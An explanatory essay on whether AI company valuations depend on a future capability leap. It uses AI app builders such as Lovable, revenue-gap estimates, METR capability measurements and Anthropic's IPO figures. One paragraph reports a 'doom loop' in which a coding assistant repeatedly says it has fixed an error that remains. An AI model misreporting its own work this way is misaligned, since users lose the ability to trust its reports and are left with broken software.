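# Do AI valuations depend on a future leap in capability? The evidence from AI app builders

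## How AI app builders work and how their makers are valued

With an AI app builder, the customer describes in plain language what an application should do, an AI model writes the code, and the company behind the builder hosts the result on the web. The best-known builders are Lovable, from a Stockholm company of the same name, and its competitors Replit, Bolt and v0. The makers aim these products largely at people who do not code, though some professional programmers use them too.

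Making software this way is called "vibe coding". The user tells an AI what they want and reads little or none of the code it returns. Contrary Research, an investment research firm, credits the phrase to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI.

Investors value the largest of these companies in the billions of dollars. Lovable, for example, raised money at a $13.3 billion valuation in August 2026. One view is that such prices make sense only if AI becomes much more capable, while another is that present capability is enough to support them. To judge between these views, we need to know what customers buy, what the companies themselves have to buy, and how investors arrive at these valuations.

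### One request, from prompt to hosted site

Suppose a hairdresser wants a website where clients create an account, pick a time and pay a deposit. *From Prompt to Product* (Moore, Li and colleagues, 2025), a market overview from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, distinguishes static websites, which mainly show information, from applications, which need things like a database and a login system. The hairdresser needs an application because the site has to store each client's booking. Applications are harder to generate than static websites.

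On Lovable, the hairdresser types the request into a chat panel, perhaps attaching a price list. If the request leaves something undecided, the agent (the AI model together with the software that lets it take actions) can reply with a card of up to four questions. It makes sense to start a job this size in Lovable's Plan mode, where the agent inspects the project and writes a plan covering the pages, the data to store and the order of work. The hairdresser can edit the plan, and the agent doesn't change any code until the hairdresser approves it.

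The agent then writes the front end (the pages that clients see) and the back end (the database, the login checks and the code that runs on a server). Lovable describes the work as a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts with its tools and checks the result before moving on. The agent can work on a single message for up to ten hours. It can also test the site in a browser, but Lovable says most of its testing tools run only when the customer asks for them. If a hairdresser doesn't ask the agent to check for double bookings, the site may let two clients book the same slot.

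The database and logins run on a back end that Lovable operates using open-source software from another company, Supabase. By default, it turns on when a request needs it. Lovable's built-in payments go through Stripe or Paddle and cover digital products such as subscriptions and downloads. A haircut isn't a digital product, so the safer choice is probably the method in Lovable's *Connect your own Stripe account*. The hairdresser supplies a key from the salon's Stripe account, the agent builds the checkout, and the money goes straight to the salon.

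A preview of the site appears next to the chat. The hairdresser clicks through it and types requests to fix any faults. If the code fails to build, a "Try to fix" button appears, and the agent reads the error logs and attempts a repair. Lovable blocks publishing while the latest build is failing. But a site can build successfully and still charge every deposit twice, and there may be no error message for the agent to start from. On a one-person project, the hairdresser has to notice such a fault. Lovable advises users to then describe it and ask the agent to investigate, or to return to an earlier version and word the request more clearly.

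In February 2025, Moore and colleagues explained why repairs can go wrong. The agent has to find the right lines among many files, and a change in one place can break something elsewhere. They also described a "doom loop", in which the assistant keeps reporting that it has fixed an error when it hasn't. Models have improved a great deal since then, so their account is better evidence of how repairs fail than of how often they fail today.

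When the preview looks right, the hairdresser publishes the site, and Lovable hosts it. A customer who later leaves Lovable can move the front end to many other hosts, but Lovable supports moving the built-in back end only to versions of Supabase. Moving the database alone leaves the logins and stored files behind.

### What the company makes and what it buys

Much of the intelligence in this process comes from a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general models. In Anthropic's customer case study *Lovable helps anyone create software 20x faster with Claude*, Lovable's product lead Alexandre Pesant says the company built a "harness" around a main agent, which hands tasks to smaller agents and matches each one to a suitable model. Lovable also makes the chat interface, the connections to services like Stripe, and the tests it runs on each new Claude release. Those tests measure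 how often the system produces an app that is broken or isn't what the user asked for.

Lovable tells customers that its public documentation does not disclose which models it uses, but its suppliers are publicly known. *Lovable and Google expand multiyear AI and cloud collaboration* (Çıtak, 2026) reported a deal that gives the company access to both Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In September 2026, Lovable's *Blog* announced that Claude Opus 5.5 was available in the product. Lovable does not depend entirely on these suppliers, because it also further trains open-source models itself. Bolt is built in a similar way. *Review of Tools for Zero-Code LLM Based Application Development* (Pattnayak and Bohra, 2025) describes it as using Claude to write the code and the hosting company Netlify to put the result online.

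A product built this way improves when its suppliers' models improve. Pesant calls Claude Sonnet 3.5 the first model that "made agents work", and credits Claude Opus 4.5 with a step up in reliability on long tasks that opened "a new class of projects". These comments come from a case study that Anthropic published to market its models, but Lovable doesn't obviously benefit from crediting a supplier with its product's turning points, which makes the comments easier to believe. However, rivals can buy the same models. In mid-2025, Contrary Research listed this dependence on suppliers among Lovable's main risks, since a change in a supplier's prices, terms or performance could hurt the service or its margins.

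### Credits, and what a failed repair costs

Customers typically pay a monthly subscription that includes credits, which are prepaid units the company uses to charge for AI work, and they can buy more when those run out. According to Lovable's *Credits and usage*, a credit on the Pro plan is worth $0.25. Turning a button gray might use half a credit, adding a login 1.20 credits, and building a landing page with images 2 credits. So the hairdresser's login costs about 30 cents. The same balance pays for hosting and the database once the site is live. If it reaches zero, apps that use the built-in back end pause.

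Lovable gives no cost estimate before a build because the cost depends on work that the agent discovers along the way. By default, the agent stops and asks before continuing once a single message has used 20 credits ($5 on the Pro plan), but customers can change this setting.

The charge depends on the work done, whether or not it succeeds. Lovable's help page *I lost credits because the AI produced an error* says that a prompt uses credits even if the result isn't what the customer expected. The page also recommends the "Try to fix" button as a free remedy, but Lovable now limits customers to ten free fixes, each of which becomes available again after 24 hours. Further fixes cost the normal rate. The button is for build errors, so it would not help with the double deposit.

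Replit also charges by effort, and can bill for planning that changes no code. It does not refund AI charges because, it says, each charge reflects computing the company has already used. An AI model has to read the code and write changes whether its diagnosis of the fault is right or wrong, and a wrong diagnosis can easily take longer.

The sums are often small. If the hairdresser needs five attempts to repair the deposits, at 1.2 credits each, the bill is $1.50, of which $1.20 went on the four failed attempts. The bill grows when each attempt is long or when every repair causes a new fault, but the lost evenings probably matter more than the money. A failed repair may help the company sell more credits this month, but it also increases what the company pays for AI models and gives the customer a reason to leave.

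### From revenue to a valuation

A small invented company, Acorn, can illustrate the terms investors use. Acorn is an app builder with 10,000 subscribers who each pay $25 a month.

Acorn took in $250,000 last month. Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, projects that month over a full year by multiplying it by twelve, which gives $3 million. If Acorn's monthly revenue grew evenly from nothing over the past year, it collected only about $1.6 million in that time. ARR has no binding accounting definition, and companies differ over what they count in it.

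If investors value Acorn at $60 million, its revenue multiple (valuation divided by annual revenue or ARR) is 20. If the valuation is divided by the money Acorn actually collected, the multiple is about 37.

Churn is the share of customers, or of their revenue, that a company loses in a given period. If Acorn loses 5% of its subscribers a month, about 5,400 of its original 10,000 remain after a year, and it has to sign up 6,000 new ones during that year to keep its total at 10,000.

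Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If Acorn earns $250,000 a month and pays $100,000 for AI models and $25,000 for hosting, its gross margin is 50%. If the model bill doubles and revenue stays the same, the margin drops to 10%. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reported that the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June because of the cost of AI models. At minus 50%, a company spends $1.50 to serve a customer who pays $1. Harvey's margin turned positive again after the company built its own model on Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

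The $60 million comes from a funding round. Acorn has 9.5 million shares and creates 500,000 new ones, which an investor buys at $6 each, for $3 million. Acorn now has 10 million shares, and valuing them all at $6 gives $60 million, although the investor bought only 5% of them.

Lovable's valuation arose the same way. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* reports that the company raised $400 million at a valuation of $13.3 billion, so the price paid for about 3% of the company set the valuation of the whole. That calculation values every share equally, although venture investors usually get shares with extra protections, such as being first in line for the proceeds if the company sells for less than they hoped. The valuation also reflects the opinion of those who bought, since someone who thinks it is too high has no simple way to bet against a private company.

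A price like Acorn's only makes sense if the company grows. At $3 million of ARR and a 50% gross margin, it earns $1.5 million a year before salaries and other overheads, and its $60 million price is forty times that. The growth might come from more hairdressers hearing about the current product, or from a better product that better AI makes possible, and the multiple doesn't distinguish between the two.

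### Three meanings of "future capability"

People who say that AI prices depend on future capability can mean at least three different things.

One is continued progress, in which AI models keep improving at roughly the recent pace. The hairdresser's next site would then need two repairs rather than this one's five, and would cost less to build.

Another is unsupervised reliability, the ability to build and maintain an app that works and is secure without an expert checking it. With it, the hairdresser could describe the site once and then safely take strangers' money and phone numbers through it for years. Continued progress might eventually reach that threshold, but expecting progress is different from expecting it to get that far, because a product can improve every few months and still need an expert to check it.

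The last is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions differ a lot, but here it means AI that matches a well-educated adult across cognitive work. Such an AI could run the salon's bookings, accounts and advertising, and the website would be a small part of the job.

Unsupervised reliability and AGI would each be a capability leap, a change in what AI can do that allows uses current products cannot serve. Continued progress need not be one. A price can depend on any of the three without the others. An investor might buy Lovable shares expecting only steadily better models, and might even fear AGI, since the hairdresser could then go directly to the lab that made it. In 2025, both Contrary Research and Moore and colleagues raised the possibility that Anthropic and OpenAI would start serving non-programmers themselves. Much of the dispute comes from confusing these three meanings. "These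 prices need AGI" and "the models get better every month" could both be true, even though they sound opposed.

If AI models stayed as they are in December 2026, while companies went on finding customers, cutting costs and improving their harnesses, share prices would almost certainly fall somewhat, because a buyer of shares in a fast-growing AI company is probably paying something for the chance of better models. The disagreement is about whether the companies would lose most of their value.

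If a hairdresser gives up on the product after the fifth failed repair, that is evidence that it doesn't work reliably without supervision, at least for that job. Whether the company's valuation requires that reliability depends on what paying customers use the product for. In early 2025 Moore and colleagues found that people mostly built prototypes, and that many would not rely on these tools for a site with a large audience. By August 2026 Lovable was citing a survey of its users in which nearly eight in ten were building something they hoped to make money from, and more than a third of those were already earning revenue. Someone testing an idea can tolerate a bug that would ruin a business taking deposits. A complaint counts against a valuation when the customer stops paying, when the repairs cost the company more than the customer brings in, or when the customer belongs to a group whose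 future spending investors are counting on.

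## The case that prices assume a capability leap

This case usually starts from the industry's spending. Companies are putting so much money into data centers that present AI products may never earn it back, so anyone who buys their shares at today's prices must be counting on much more capable AI. App builders matter to this argument because they are customers of the frontier labs. When a hairdresser pays Lovable, part of the money goes to the lab whose model wrote the code, which passes part of it to a data center owner, which passes part of that to a chipmaker. For all of these companies to make a profit, a great many people like the hairdresser have to pay.

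### How much revenue the chips require

The best-known estimate of the total comes from *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023 by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn started from the chipmaker Nvidia's sales of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), which looked likely to reach a rate of $50 billion a year by December. He assumed that each dollar spent on a GPU requires about another dollar to run it in a data center, which brings the cost to $100 billion. He also assumed that the companies using the chips to sell something need a 50% margin, so their customers have to pay $200 billion over the lifetime of one year's chips.

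He then guessed generously that current or near-term AI revenue was $10 billion a year each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for six other companies. OpenAI had about $1 billion. That left a shortfall of at least $125 billion.

Cahn has updated the figure every year since. In June 2024, Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* gave the simplest version of the formula, which doubles Nvidia's yearly rate of sales to cover the rest of the data center, then doubles the result for the margin. The chip sales for 2024 to 2026 in this table are Cahn's totals divided by four.

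| Date of estimate | Nvidia's sales, yearly rate | Cost of data centers | Revenue required over the chips' life |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

*AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) gives a second way to calculate the latest figure for required revenue. Most forecasts put the 2026 data-center spending of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at around $750 billion, and Cahn doubles that to get the same $1.5 trillion. He puts the revenue required by everything the industry has built since ChatGPT launched at roughly $3 trillion. A TechCrunch article that appeared in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI loses top exec Fidji Simo* mistakenly described the $1.5 trillion as infrastructure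 spending for 2026, which is twice what Cahn estimates the companies are spending.

The revenue required depends heavily on the margin. At a 50% margin, $750 billion of spending requires $1.5 trillion in revenue, but at 30% it requires about $1.07 trillion. The $1.5 trillion is spread over the chips' lifetime, so the annual figure depends on how long they last. It comes to $500 billion a year over three years, or $300 billion a year over five, which is equivalent to a billion people each paying $25 a month for an app builder. In a similar calculation, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz found that if chips become obsolete in three years rather than five, the industry needs $276 billion a year, 7.9 times its revenue when he wrote.

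For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion of annualized revenue by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Other companies sell AI too, so the real gap is smaller than the one between these figures, but it's still large.

Some readers of the 2023 post replied that data centers are like railroads, which have to be built before the passengers come. Cahn agreed that customers would come but doubted that the investors who paid for the chips would benefit. The owner of the only railroad between two cities can set its own price, but computing sold by the hour is close to a commodity, so competition pushes its price down toward the cost of running the machines. Chips also lose value quickly because Nvidia keeps selling better ones. So if it takes more capable AI to bring in the customers,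 that AI has to arrive within a few years to help the people who bought this year's chips.

The arithmetic doesn't show that the money has to come from more capable AI, though. A billion extra subscribers to the products of December 2026 would also close the revenue gap. The case for a capability leap therefore needs a further argument that present products can't close it.

### "Nothing short of AGI"

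Cahn made that argument himself, at least about the largest plans. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, a blog post from October 2025, he wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments that companies were proposing for the coming decade. The Guardian's Dan Milmo quoted the line in *‘We could hit a wall’* in January 2026. Cahn was responding to talk of building data centers that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. He thought that Microsoft and Amazon were mostly trying to sell the AI that already existed, but that Oracle, Meta and the data-center company CoreWeave were going much further and relying on debt to do it. He could see no goal except AGI that would explain their push.

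Cahn didn't define AGI in the post. Milmo describes it as AI with human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, able to replace people in white-collar jobs such as accountancy and law.

Cahn worried that the probability of AGI implied by companies' spending was rising while the probability implied by researchers' beliefs seemed to be falling. The second seemed to be falling because he thought progress in new models had slowed, and because several prominent researchers had pushed back their dates for AGI. Two months later, his *AI in 2026* put AGI in the 2030s at the earliest and warned that today's data centers might be out of date by then. He still expected people to adopt existing AI products quickly.

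In his July 2026 update, Cahn writes that AI coding has given companies a clearer way to earn back what they spend on data centers, and he attributes a new acceleration in spending to agents that can work on long tasks. He adds that stock prices now reflect this. The update doesn't mention AGI. Within nine months, he had gone from saying that only AGI could justify the planned spending to explaining both spending and share prices by an improvement well short of it.

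However, the case can hold even if investors don't think AGI is likely. *AI's double bubble trouble*, a Financial Times column by John Thornhill (2025), asked whether OpenAI could be worth $500 billion without attaining AGI, and compared such valuations, at worst, to expensive lottery tickets. Thornhill also reported a thought experiment from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that a company with AGI and then superintelligence would probably be worth far more than any other company in history.

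A small chance of AGI can account for most of a lab's price, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a lab would be worth $300 billion if AI only improves gradually and $5 trillion if the lab builds AGI, which investors think has a 10% chance of happening. They should pay 0.9 × $300 billion plus 0.1 × $5 trillion, or $770 billion. About 65% of that price comes from an outcome they think is unlikely. If they later become sure that AGI isn't coming, the price falls to $300 billion, even though nothing has gone wrong with the business. Investors could well be pricing frontier labs this way. The same reasoning suits app builders less well, because AGI might let customers like the hairdresser do without them.

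### Whether present products are good enough to sell

The software engineer Stephen Diehl, in *What is AI actually worth?*, argues more broadly that present AI can't support present prices. In his view, developers get smaller improvements as they keep adding data and computing power. The models aren't reliable, consistent or accurate enough for most office work, and he sees no breakthrough coming that would change this. Even the companies that make coding assistants, which he considers the most legitimate use of AI, lose money and depend on a few model suppliers. He concludes that the whole industry is worth "tens of billions, not trillions", and that investors who pay more are paying for a breakthrough they have talked themselves into expecting.

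His estimate of the industry's value, in the tens of billions, is out of date. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue alone at around $65 billion in September 2026, so that estimate would be less than a year's sales at two companies.

Diehl's complaint about reliability holds up better. The hairdresser whose site charges every deposit twice has the problem he describes. But Diehl treats work that needs checking as worth very little, and many customers evidently disagree. A programmer who reads the code before using it can get a lot of value from a model that is sometimes wrong. The hairdresser can't read the code, so Diehl's argument probably applies more strongly to app builders than to the labs that supply them.

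### What borrowing adds

Cahn's calculation doesn't distinguish between spending funded by profits and spending funded by debt, but the difference matters a lot. Milmo cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that companies will spend $2.9 trillion on data centers by 2028, with the hyperscalers' own cash covering about half. Much of the rest has to come from lenders, who must be repaid on a fixed date. If better AI is expected in 2028 but arrives in 2031, shareholders will be disappointed for a few years, but a data-center operator with loans due in 2029 could go bankrupt.

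The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warned about this borrowing, calling the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and saying that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's amount and around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reported that the Bank's estimate of what these companies may owe rises to just over $4 trillion when it also includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees.

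The Bank also thought that share prices still looked high on some measures after recent falls, and that they depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits investors expect from AI. This warning is about profits, so it would apply just as much if AI became far more capable but competition kept prices low.

The borrowing also counts a little against the case for a leap. A bondholder gets the same interest whether the borrower builds AGI or sells a lot of coding software, so lenders earn nothing extra from a leap. If they thought that only AGI could produce the repayments, they would be foolish to lend at ordinary rates. But this is weak evidence about the hyperscalers, because their lenders can rely on the profits from search, advertising and cloud computing. Newer borrowers such as CoreWeave, which don't have those businesses, are a better test.

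### What would happen if AI stopped improving

One way to examine whether prices assume a capability leap is to ask which companies would lose value if every AI model stayed at its present level while everything else carried on.

One answer is that if models stopped improving, the frontier labs would lose a great deal while startups and established technology companies gained. A lab can charge more than its rivals because it keeps releasing better models. Without those releases, rivals would catch up and the price of using a model would fall toward the cost of running it. Every company that buys from the labs would then pay less, and would no longer fear that the next model will make its own product obsolete.

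The labs may also know better than anyone how to get good work out of their models, and they build their own tools around them, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. If this gives them a large lead, their valuations might stall for a while and then start growing again. One objection is that the lead is small, because the software around a model is a far smaller project than the model itself, and a good team of five could plausibly write a better version than the lab's. Lovable is some evidence for this, since it wrote its own software around models it buys. But Lovable mostly serves people who can't code, so its success doesn't show that outsiders can beat the labs at tools for professionals.

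The first answer seems more likely to be right about the labs, although a freeze would also soften the fall by sparing them the cost of training ever larger models. Harvey, the legal AI company, escaped its negative margins by building on a Chinese model, which suggests how customers behave once a cheaper model is good enough.

If there were a freeze, Lovable would probably have smaller bills from Anthropic and Google, but its product would improve only as fast as its own engineers could improve the harness. The hairdresser would still need about five attempts to fix the deposits. An investor could gain if they expected Lovable to sell today's product to many more people, but would lose badly if they expected the product to work reliably without supervision. Because a freeze could hurt Anthropic while helping Lovable, evidence that a lab's price assumes better AI doesn't automatically apply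 to an app builder's price.

### Whether progress is stalling

If prices do assume better AI, the risk to investors depends on how likely AI is to stop improving. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Milmo that there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning some unforeseen difficulty that researchers can't solve quickly, and that a financial crash could follow. In the same article, David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, compares scaling up present methods to trying to reach the moon with taller ladders. Bengio nevertheless called a stall a "minority scenario" and expects AI to keep advancing.

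Measurements since then support his expectation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

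METR also assessed AI progress inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes the findings (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that speeds up its own development). METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. These findings directly contradict Diehl's account of shrinking improvements. Outsiders can't follow all of METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

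Models are improving more slowly at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that pass a check, which is hard to do when success is a matter of judgment.

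A booking site falls somewhere in between. A computer can easily check whether the site charged a deposit once or twice, but someone has to think to check, and the hairdresser may not. A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. At an 80% success rate, the horizon is much shorter, and by Todd's account it passed three hours in April 2026. A business that takes customers' money needs far more than 80% reliability. So METR's results are strong evidence of continued progress but much weaker evidence that AI will soon be reliable without supervision.

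Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had reached 94% by September 2026.

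Revenue beat the forecasts by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that about five months early. Todd predicted $225 billion for the frontier labs by the end of the year, and he thinks revenue is the one area where he may have been too optimistic. He also notes that, as he and most other forecasters expected, AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Someone who bought AI shares in 2025 expecting models to improve quickly has been right about the models, but a valuation also depends on how quickly better models lead to sales.

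### Which future each argument depends on

Bengio's warning is about continued progress. He says that many of the people investing trillions expect advances to go on "fairly regularly at the current pace", and a stall would disappoint them even if none of them believed in AGI. The same is true of the freeze, because a lab could lose much of its value just by no longer being ahead. On the evidence from METR and Todd, continued progress is a reasonable bet for investors.

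Diehl mainly argues that AI must do office work reliably without supervision before it can be worth trillions, and he thinks it won't be that reliable. Enough paying customers would close Cahn's revenue gap and address the Bank of England's warning, so neither depends on a particular level of capability.

On AGI, Thornhill and Cahn were talking about different things. Thornhill asked about the price of a company. His question is a serious one for OpenAI, though he didn't estimate what OpenAI would be worth without AGI. Cahn's "nothing short of AGI" was about investments that companies were proposing for the next ten years. A company can cancel a data center it hasn't built, and its share price today reflects only what investors expect it to build and earn. Suppose Acorn, the invented app builder valued at $60 million, announced that it would spend $1 billion on chips by 2035, a plan that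 might make sense only if AGI arrived. Investors who expected Acorn to drop the plan without AGI could still value the company at $60 million because of its 10,000 subscribers and the new ones they expected it to find.

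## The case that present capability is enough

An investor who gives no weight to AGI can still think a frontier lab is worth a trillion dollars, because several ordinary technology companies are worth more than that. On this view, the AI of December 2026 is already useful enough to earn an enormous income, and the companies that sell it mainly need time to find customers.

### A lab as one more big technology company

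The argument dates from when investors valued the labs in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Several technology companies were already worth more than $1 trillion each without having needed AGI. Nvidia is best left out of this comparison, because its share price depends so heavily on the AI boom. Existing AI seemed good enough to disrupt much of what the technology sector sells, so a lab that captured a large share of that market, even slowly, could earn enough to justify its price. On a generous estimate, the labs might have been worth four times what investors were paying.

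The labs have become much more expensive since then. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025. In November 2026 the company set a price range for its IPO, its first sale of shares to the public, that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, more than seven times as much. Some people had floated $2 trillion a few weeks before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). The $1.4 trillion is "fully diluted" (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO, $1.4 Trillion*), which means it includes shares the company may have to issue later, such as those for employees with stock options. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) put the same offering at up to $1.02 trillion, probably because it excludes those shares. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March.

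Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet were each worth more than $3 trillion at the end of 2025, so Anthropic at $1.4 trillion would be worth less than half as much as any of them. The comparison still holds, but investors have much less room for disappointment than a year ago.

The financial data company PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's previous valuation of $965 billion requires $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at a gross margin of 40% to 50%. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, a $1.4 trillion valuation would require roughly $500 billion to $650 billion.

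Alphabet takes in about $400 billion a year, based on figures from a Stanford lecture by Apoorv Agrawal, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter Capital. Agrawal said Alphabet has about 4 billion users and takes in $100 a year from each, according to 赵's *知名PE合伙人斯坦福授课*, a report on the lecture for a Chinese news site. Under PitchBook's estimate, Anthropic would therefore have to reach about Alphabet's present size within four years. Very few companies have ever become that large, but Alphabet did it by selling advertising and cloud computing, without AGI.

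Agrawal's figures also suggest that OpenAI could earn more from its current models by showing advertisements. ChatGPT has about a billion users and brings in about $10 a year from each, because around 95% of them pay nothing. Meta gets about $70 per user. If OpenAI matched that, ChatGPT would bring in $70 billion a year instead of $10 billion. Agrawal expects AI companies to try advertising, though people may not like it in what feels like a private conversation.

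The comparison works better for one lab than for all of them together. Anthropic and OpenAI can't both win the same customers, and if either takes a large share of the market from Alphabet and Microsoft, those companies' shareholders lose. Total spending on technology has to grow a lot for every AI company to be worth its current price.

### What Anthropic and Nvidia have earned

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported these figures from the filing of November 2:

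| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

A year earlier, quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares and a $2 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company mainly blamed the loss on computing rented under short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year deals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put the bill for the short-term computing at about $5 billion.

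The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from convertible notes, debt that holders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss.

These accounts are good evidence that AI well short of AGI can earn a lot of money, but weaker evidence about what would happen if capability stayed fixed, because Anthropic kept releasing new models while its revenue grew. Some customers presumably signed up or spent more because the new models were better.

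Nvidia has earned far more. In August it reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion and net income of $59.7 billion. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) called that the most profitable quarter in capitalism's history. In November Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the following quarter. It expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter after that, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

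But Nvidia's revenue is a cost to the companies that buy its chips. Its results show that those companies have money and expect to need a great deal of computing. Cahn's calculation raised the question of whether those companies' own customers will pay enough to cover the chips, and another record quarter at Nvidia increases the amount those customers would have to pay.

### How revenue could grow with the same models

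If most firms use only a small part of what current models can do, AI revenue could grow for years with capability fixed. For example, a hair salon might still take bookings by phone because its owner hasn't tried an app builder such as Lovable, which could make it a booking site today. When the owner does, Lovable and the lab whose model writes the code will both earn more, even if the model hasn't changed. Large companies can take longer to adopt AI because they have to connect it to their records, train staff and decide who checks the output.

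Surveys suggest that AI use has plenty of room to grow at present capability. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

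Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year. By a rough calculation, it would have to grow to five to six and a half times that, or by about 50% to 60% a year, to reach PitchBook's range for 2030. If everyone in Gallup's 53% used AI daily, there would be 3.3 times as many daily users as now, and each would have to bring in one and a half to two times as much revenue. That looks possible without better models, as long as Anthropic keeps its market share and other countries follow a similar path. But it would leave almost no room to add daily users among the people Gallup found had already tried AI at work, and it supports only the older valuation of $965 billion.

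Today's models can do long tasks that models from even a year ago could not, and few companies have had time to reorganize around them. This weakens the objection that companies may already have found the best uses of AI because they have had strong reasons to look for profitable ones since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

McKinsey's figures are a bigger problem for the argument. *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. If firms were steadily learning to use AI well, that share should be rising. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found something similar in company accounts. His *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (2026) looked at the 493 companies in the S&P 500 index outside the seven biggest technology firms. They are spending heavily on AI, but he saw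 no effect on their profit margins.

Real benefits can fail to show up in profit margins, though. If AI saves every accounting firm the same number of hours, competition may force them all to cut their fees, and the savings go to clients. Each firm still has to pay for AI, because it would lose business without it.

Customers' spending is more direct evidence, but it is mixed. An economist in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (Ma, 2026) argues that the slow payoff implies a growing reluctance to pay for AI. Yet an index cited in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026) shows that total spending on language models roughly doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, even though the price of a token (the small piece of text by which labs charge) has fallen by more than 90% since 2023. Companies responded to lower prices by using much more AI. So adoption can probably support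 several more years of growth, but McKinsey's flat figure is a reason to doubt that this growth will be fast enough to justify Anthropic's valuation.

### Customers' money and investors' money

Revenue is less reassuring if the customers are spending money that investors gave them. In a note that Apollo (2026) published on August 7, Slok argued that the profits of the AI boom are "funded by investors rather than earned from customers". He calculated an average operating margin of 41% for companies that make chips and equipment, and minus 59% for those that make models and applications. The chipmakers' profits are real, but Slok thinks they depend on someone continuing to cover the losses of the model and application companies.

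At a margin of minus 59%, customers cover about 63% of a lab's costs, and investors or lenders have to cover the rest. If investors and lenders stopped, the lab would have to cut its spending on computing, and chip sales would fall.

The risk can spread to companies such as Oracle, which signed a $300 billion deal to supply OpenAI with computing. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Oracle has nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion of lease commitments for AI projects that haven't started. Oracle therefore needs OpenAI to keep getting money from customers or investors.

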